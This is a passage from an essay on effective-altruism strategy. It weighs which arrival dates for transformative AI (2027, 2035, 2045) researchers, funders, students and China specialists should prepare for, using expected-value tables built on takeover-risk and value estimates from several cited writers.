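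The added risk of waiting from 2027 to 2035 would have to be about 3.4% a year on Taylor's figures, or 5.6% on MacAskill's, to cancel the other advantages of 2035. These rates are 25 to 30 times what Taylor and MacAskill assume. A planner would need to expect a catastrophe within a generation for this risk alone to favour short timelines.

Some of the risk of waiting also belongs in the probability of a later timeline rather than in V. If a pandemic ended civilisation in 2038, nobody would build transformative AI in 2045, so the 2045 timeline would be less likely, but the value of success on it would be the same. Only disasters that humanity survives, such as a war that leaves fewer democracies, can make success in 2045 worth less. MacAskill attributes about half of the expected loss from catastrophes to extinction, and the rest to damage to later values and the chance that survivors would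 have to go through the same dangerous period again.

#### Whether the dangerous period ends

The argument for hurrying assumes that superintelligence would make the world much safer. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, tests the general form of this assumption, the belief that humanity faces a high risk now but a very low one if it survives the next few centuries. Let r be the risk of an existential catastrophe in each dangerous century, N the number of such centuries and V_safe the value of a future that begins after them. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

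f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·f·V_safe

where v is the value of one century. The first term can never exceed v, so nearly all the value comes from the second, which shrinks exponentially as the dangerous period gets longer. With a risk of 20% a century during the period and 0.1% after it, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 20 centuries of human life if the danger lasts one century, 8 if it lasts five, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty.

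The same formula implies that an eighteen-year delay reduces the chance of reaching safety by only about 4% if the risk is 20% a century, a figure that for most pessimists already includes AI. That is close to the 2–3% fall in Taylor and MacAskill's catastrophe factors between 2027 and 2045.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will ever fall so far. If every century instead carries the same 20% risk, the expected future is worth only four centuries like the present one. The eighteen years before a late arrival would then be no more dangerous than the eighteen years after an early one, so hurrying would gain nothing. The value of success, which Taylor and MacAskill compare across timelines, would also be small on all of them, because hardly any future would last long enough to be near-best. Their comparison and the case for hurrying therefore both need transformative AI, or something else, to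 permanently reduce the danger.

#### The best date and the best date to prepare for

The value of success also helps show which arrival date would be best for the world, a separate question from leverage. Multiplying V by the chance of no takeover gives the expected value of the future. With McAleese's rough takeover risks of 45%, 37% and 27%, the recomputed products are as follows.

| Expected value of the future (Q × V) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
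|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.116 | 0.173 | 0.114 |
| MacAskill (82% for power in 2045) | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.031 |

On both sets of figures, 2035 is the best of the three dates. Waiting from 2027 to 2035 raises the expected value by 50% for Taylor and by 79% for MacAskill. Waiting another ten years lowers it, because the fall in V outweighs the continued fall in takeover risk. The value of a delay therefore depends on its cause. A pause that China joined would give the world more time without necessarily changing who leads, so V would fall less after 2035 than it does in these figures. A slowdown by American companies alone would give the world some of that extra time but bring the Chinese lead forward, and might produce the distribution of power that Taylor expects in 2045 much sooner.

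## Which timelines suit which people, money and kinds of work

The best arrival date for the world may not be the best one for a particular person to prepare for. Even if a senior researcher, a foundation and a first-year student agreed on every forecast, they might do the most good by preparing for different years, because they can achieve different things by each deadline.

In their January note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work against AI takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years. People who know the field well and can start at once should focus on the shorter end of that range. An additional experienced person reduces risk more when time is short, probably by enough to outweigh the lower value of success on short timelines. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums take years to spend well. People who want to improve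 the future if AI doesn't take over should focus on timelines longer than ten years, because humans are more likely to keep control on those timelines.

These conclusions leave out how likely each date is, which a decision also has to take into account.

### The same odds for everyone

Suppose a researcher, a funder and a student all think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, 35% in 2035 and 15% in 2045. They also accept Taylor's estimates of how good a future without a takeover would be, with the 2045 figure recomputed. The good each person does by aiming at a date is the probability of that date, times the estimated value of the future, times the percentage points of takeover risk that person could remove.

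| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the date | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Value of a future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.157 |
| Researcher: points of risk removed | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Researcher: good done** | **0.158** | **0.095** | **0.012** |
| Funder: points of risk removed | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Funder: good done** | **0.053** | **0.113** | **0.028** |
| Student: points of risk removed | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
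| **Student: good done** | **0.011** | **0.095** | **0.035** |

The figures for risk removed are illustrative guesses. No individual could remove a whole percentage point, but dividing every figure by a thousand would not change the comparison. The researcher should aim at 2027, and the funder and the student at 2035, although all three think 2027 is the most likely date.

On these odds and values, aiming at 2027 is better for anyone who can remove at least 0.9 times as much risk in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case (0.35 × 0.27, divided by 0.5 × 0.21). This ratio is 1.5 for the researcher, 0.42 for the funder and 0.1 for the student, so only the researcher does better by aiming at 2027. The funder would have to remove 1.08 points of risk in the 2027 case, more than double the current figure, to reach break-even. If 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, the break-even ratio would be 1.29 on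 Taylor's values and 1.54 on MacAskill's. The researcher would then do better aiming at 2027 on Taylor's values, but slightly better aiming at 2035 on MacAskill's.

Even if abilities stay the same, a change in the odds can change which date each person should aim at. With 2045 fixed at 15%, the researcher should switch to 2035 if the chance of 2027 falls below 39%, and the funder should switch to 2027 only if it rises above 64%. Between those figures, the two should aim at different dates. The AI Futures Project's estimate for AI better than top experts before 2028, 35–65%, covers nearly the same range. Scott Alexander's forecast gives each of the three dates roughly a 25% chance, in which case the researcher should still aim at 2027, but only by a small margin (0.079 against 0.068). Ord gives only about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, so on his forecast even the researcher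 should aim at 2035.

### People who can start now

The researcher's figure of 1.5 points for 2027 assumes that a builder uses the results. That is plausible for someone who works at a leading company, or whose former colleagues do. If an equally skilled researcher knows nobody there, and this halves the chance that a company adopts the work, the 2027 figure falls to 0.75 points. That is below the break-even ratio if the researcher could make the contacts in eight more years. That researcher could join a company or an institute that already has access, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or plan for a later date.

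Some work particularly suits short timelines. Taylor and MacAskill give the example of detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use, and Delaney gives the example of governance work inside AI companies. Both depend on details of today's models and organisations, which are least likely to change within a year.

The last chance to influence events may also come before transformative AI arrives. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January 2027. If that model automated AI research in the autumn, a method that changed its pretraining data would have to be ready by January, while a better way to monitor it could arrive months later. Races between companies also bring the last chance forward, because companies are harder to persuade once they have committed to a launch date. Someone planning for transformative AI at the end of 2027 may therefore have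 much less than a year to influence it.

Other work could be most useful after AGI arrives. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that people should plan around the years when they can have the most impact. These are probably the years just before and after AGI, but if takeoff is slow, there could still be a lot to do 10 or 15 years later. For example, someone who works on the legal status of AI systems might be most useful once companies are selling systems that seem to have interests of their own. A fast takeoff would leave little of that extra time.

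### Money

The funder's 2027 figure is low because experienced people are scarcer than money and a year is too short to train more. Todd also thinks there is now plenty of funding for ambitious projects. The figure could rise quickly if funders could buy research without hiring people. AI agents already cost far less than human experts on some well-defined research tasks, so a funder could pay for computing power and let existing teams run many more experiments. But the same few people would have to check the results. 2027 would become the better choice only if AI labour let the funder remove more than twice as much risk as the table assumes.

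Taylor and MacAskill expect this use of money to matter most if takeoff is slow, because a fast takeoff would leave little time for it before superintelligence.

The assets a funder holds also matter. Shares in today's leading AI companies are worth most if timelines are short. If transformative AI takes until 2035, an AI winter may have cut their value, or other companies may have overtaken them. But a funder should generally aim at 2035, and an extra dollar does the most good in a slump. A donor whose wealth is all in Anthropic shares risks having the most money when it is hardest to spend and the least when it would be most useful. Selling some of the shares would reduce that mismatch, even if it lowered the expected return.

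By 2045, a funder may have plenty of money and too few good places to spend it, since other funders will have entered the field and the leading developers may be in China. The table's figure of 1.2 points could be too high for a Western foundation, because Chinese law keeps most foreign money from reaching Chinese nonprofits. A foundation in Hong Kong or Singapore with an approved partner on the mainland might do better.

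Small donors face the same shortage of experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* advises people who can't change career to donate, spread clear thinking about the issue or prepare to switch later. If money is as plentiful as Todd thinks, donating is the weakest of these options for 2027, and someone with modest savings may do better to spend them on six months of retraining.

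### Students and field-builders

Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position may be 10 or 100 times more able to help than a fresh graduate. But more people enter the field over those years, so each person's help counts for less. Todd places the best year to aim for at the point where growing ability crosses declining neglect, which for most young people is a little later than the shortest scenario.

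Ignoring how likely each year is, the best year for a person comes when their ability is growing at the same percentage rate as crowding is reducing the value of their work. A tenfold gain over ten years is about 26% a year, and a hundredfold gain is about 58%. The effective altruism movement has grown 10–25% a year, but the staff of safety organisations grew about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. A student on the tenfold path would only just keep pace with the movement and would fall behind the growth in safety staff, while a student on the hundredfold path would outpace both. The case for waiting is therefore strong for people who could reach unusually influential positions, but weak for people who expect to become one competent researcher among thousands.

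Training also has to make up for the work it displaces. Todd estimates that this takes roughly four or five years if a year of training makes someone 20% more productive. A person who spends all of 2027 training would have produced 9.6 years' worth of work by the end of 2035, compared with 9 without the training. Crowding could cancel that 7% gain, since the first year's work is worth the most. If the training doubled the person's productivity, as learning machine learning might for a good programmer, the total would be 16, and the year would clearly be worthwhile. With the 2027 deadline, a person who spent the year on either kind of training would produce no work in time.

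Students can still contribute on short timelines. Todd says that organisations often name operations (management, accounting, hiring) and communications as their worst talent shortages. People with ordinary business experience can fill such jobs within months. Many narrow questions in AI policy are also so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. 80,000 Hours recommends taking an entry-level job or fellowship immediately if possible, and otherwise spending one to three years building skills.

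Field-builders have to allow time for the people they recruit and train to develop. Taylor and MacAskill therefore think that outreach to students and support for candidates for junior political office suit timelines of 2035 or 2045 much better than 2027. A person elected to a state legislature in 2028 could be in Congress by 2035. Todd's experience supports planning this far ahead. Todd wrote in 2016 that it was a good time to start working on AI, and people who started then are now often senior in important nonprofits, safety teams and governments. But those who left the field are less visible, so these successes are weak evidence of how often the plan works.

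### Work on the future that follows

The calculation is different for someone trying to make the future better if AI doesn't take over, because the good they do depends on the chance that humans stay in control. The table uses McAleese's rough takeover risks and assumes the person could raise the value of the future by one point on any timeline. The last row also multiplies by the safety community's average influence over the builder (0.93, 0.66 and 0.42). These influence figures are partly guesswork.

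| Good done by a one-point improvement | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the date were certain | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| With odds of 50%, 35% and 15% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| If the date were certain and the builder had to cooperate | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The top row is the basis of Taylor and MacAskill's advice to focus on dates like 2045. But the advantage over 2027 is only a third, and it disappears when 2027 is much more likely. With equal odds, 2045 would be the better choice. With the odds in the middle row, the person would have to achieve 2.5 times as large an improvement in 2045 for that date to be better.

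The bottom row raises a more basic difficulty, because short timelines offer more leverage for improvements that need the builder's cooperation, even before weighting each timeline by its probability. The loss of influence by 2045 outweighs the better chance of survival. A policy on how a company treats AI systems that might be conscious therefore best suits a 2027 timeline. Taylor and MacAskill's advice fits better for work that doesn't go through the builder, such as strengthening courts, improving public debate or studying what a good future would be.

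The choice of timeline depends on whether larger improvements will be possible later, which is uncertain. The main reason to expect them is that people understand the problems poorly now. Researchers have publicly analysed AI-enabled coups for only a few years, and the same is true of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government. Another decade of research could produce much better ways to prevent both.

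Preventing a coup in the United States is probably an exception, because Taylor expects that risk to fall over time. An American lawyer or congressional aide in a position to limit who controls a company's most powerful models should work on it now. The danger that a specialist in Chinese politics would work on grows with time instead.

One criticism of research on these problems is that researchers tend to assume society will have time to adopt their answers. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, a report recommending new institutions will have little effect unless a company or official can act on it within months. Researchers could make their work more robust by stating what a reader should do if only a year remains.

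### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, accepts that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates but thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He weights "most" by the quality of people's labour, so an experienced researcher counts for more than a novice. So he could still advise many students to prepare for the 2030s.

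Greenblatt's case starts with the probability of short timelines. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 Redwood Research post about AI's progress in software engineering, Greenblatt nearly doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Greenblatt has also put the chance at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. By that measure, short timelines extend to about 2031, so someone who accepts the argument could still start a three-year project.

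Greenblatt also thinks short timelines offer more leverage, partly because of crowding and the higher risk. He adds that it is easier to design an approach for a world that has changed little, and that people think more clearly about concrete, near problems than distant ones. This last benefit is mostly psychological and hard to measure, but plausible.

Finally, Greenblatt expects work for short timelines to be useful on longer ones. This strengthens the case for aiming at 2027 much more for the researcher in the first table than for the funder. If 30% of the researcher's effect carried over to 2035, the later date would become the better target only if the chance of 2027 fell below about 27%, rather than 39%. But even if everything the funder paid for were just as useful at both later dates, money aimed at 2027 would do 0.112 units of good, slightly less than the 0.113 from money aimed at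 2035.

The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that a large share of all work should go towards better futures, and that longer timelines may offer more leverage for that work. Greenblatt currently rejects both claims but is very uncertain.

### Ord's case for a broad portfolio

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord argues that the community probably undervalues work that takes five or more years to produce benefits, such as founding a research field or organisation, finishing a doctorate, changing career, rising through the ranks of government, or writing a book.

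A book takes about five years to have much effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and people then need at least a year to read it and act. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to arrive later. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in 2020, Ord thought there wasn't time for another, but now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed.

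On Greenblatt's odds the book keeps only half of its value, but it may still be worth writing. Suppose a particular author's book would do three times as much good as the best quick project. After the discount it is worth 2.4 quick projects on Ord's odds and 1.5 on Greenblatt's, so the author should write it on either forecast. But Ord accepts that direct work is more valuable now because safety is more neglected than it will be later. If that doubles the value of the quick project, the book is still the better choice on Ord's odds (2.4 against 2) but not on Greenblatt's (1.5 against 2). The two forecasts therefore lead to different choices mainly when a project is a few times better than the quick alternative, since on both forecasts an ordinary book is worth less than the quick project and an exceptional one is worth more.

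Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for timelines. Two successes support this. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But most new organisations and fields don't grow like this. Both examples also took a decade or more, so they are better evidence for aiming at 2035 or later than for starting something that needs to work by 2031.

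Ord and Greenblatt also disagree more about how the safety community as a whole should divide its effort than about what individuals should do. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that the safety community may already be concentrating on one. Nobody has measured how the community's effort divides between timelines. Much technical research concerns today's models, which suggests a focus on short timelines, while fellowships that graduate more than 2,000 people a year mainly help if AI arrives later. If 60% of experienced people already aim at dates before 2030, Greenblatt could reasonably ask for 70% and Ord for 50%, but without knowing the current share, neither can tell whether it should rise or fall.

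People planning for transformative AI in 2027 can hedge against a later arrival with little sacrifice. Ord suggests that they avoid statements that would discredit the community if nothing happened for ten years, be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments, and spend less time on the daily news about who is ahead. Theorists can hedge against an early arrival if AI systems can finish slow research, as *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues.

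### Delaney's nine considerations

Delaney lists four reasons to act on shorter timelines and five to act on longer ones. These reasons apply to some people much more than others.

| Consideration | Favours | Applies most to |
|---|---|---|
| Few others will have the chance to work on the problem | Short | People who can start at once |
| The builder and the technology are easier to predict | Short | Technical researchers; people with contacts at today's companies |
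| If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the danger lies in unusually short timelines | Short | People who think the risk is low |
| Switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse | Short | People with general skills |
| Junior people will become more senior | Long | Students |
| Some work has to happen in sequence or needs years to grow | Long | Field-builders; people working on treaties |
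| The Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to regulate AI for safety | Long | US policy staff |
| If catastrophe is likely, the worlds that survive probably have long timelines | Long | People who think the risk is very high |
| The best futures may need more preparation | Long | People working on the future after a takeover is avoided |

People in the same job can get opposite advice if they estimate the risk differently, as the third and eighth rows show. Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests acting on about the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date depends heavily on the forecast, and is 2027 on the AI Futures Project's, about 2028 on Alexander's and about 2033 on Ord's.

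Delaney also thinks people should specialise, even if they all believe the same forecast. Those in AI companies and key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary school students on longer ones. A reader suggested making a grid of projects and timelines to show which projects are useful on every timeline. Delaney's best candidate is US government policy, which matters on nearly all of them. Policy in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and long timelines.

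### Citizenship, language and work on China

The same job can therefore suit different timelines in different countries. An American official could influence a builder in 2027, but an official in Canada or France would mostly have to work through agreements that take years to negotiate. Foreign researchers can work at American companies now, but probably not on a later government project. Someone who isn't a US citizen and doesn't expect to become one should give more weight to short timelines, or to work that any builder could use, such as published safety methods.

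Combining MacAskill's odds of a Chinese win with the 50%, 35% and 15% chances of AGI in 2027, 2035 and 2045 gives China a 17% chance of building AGI first. Of those 17 percentage points, 2.5 come from 2027, 7 from 2035 and 7.5 from 2045, so about 85% of the cases in which China wins have medium or long timelines. That is a strong reason for people working on Chinese AI safety to invest in relationships and training that take a decade to mature.

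Suppose a researcher who speaks Chinese must choose between persuading Chinese developers and persuading American ones, and the two kinds of work are otherwise equally valuable. With China's share of the cases at 17%, working on China is the better choice only if the researcher is about five times as likely to succeed there (83 / 17). Most Western researchers would find that hard to achieve. It is much easier for a graduate of Tsinghua University whose former classmates work at DeepSeek, and who would be one of thousands of applicants in San Francisco. On Alexander's odds, China's share rises to 25%, and the necessary advantage falls to three times.

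The choice is also hard to reverse. Years of work with Chinese institutions can make it harder to get an American security clearance, and a job in American national security can end a person's access to Chinese researchers. Someone who could do either therefore can't count on preparing for 2027 in Washington and then turning to China if transformative AI hasn't arrived. They may have to choose before they know which timeline is right, unless they can find work that both sides accept, such as designing methods for checking each other's AI development.
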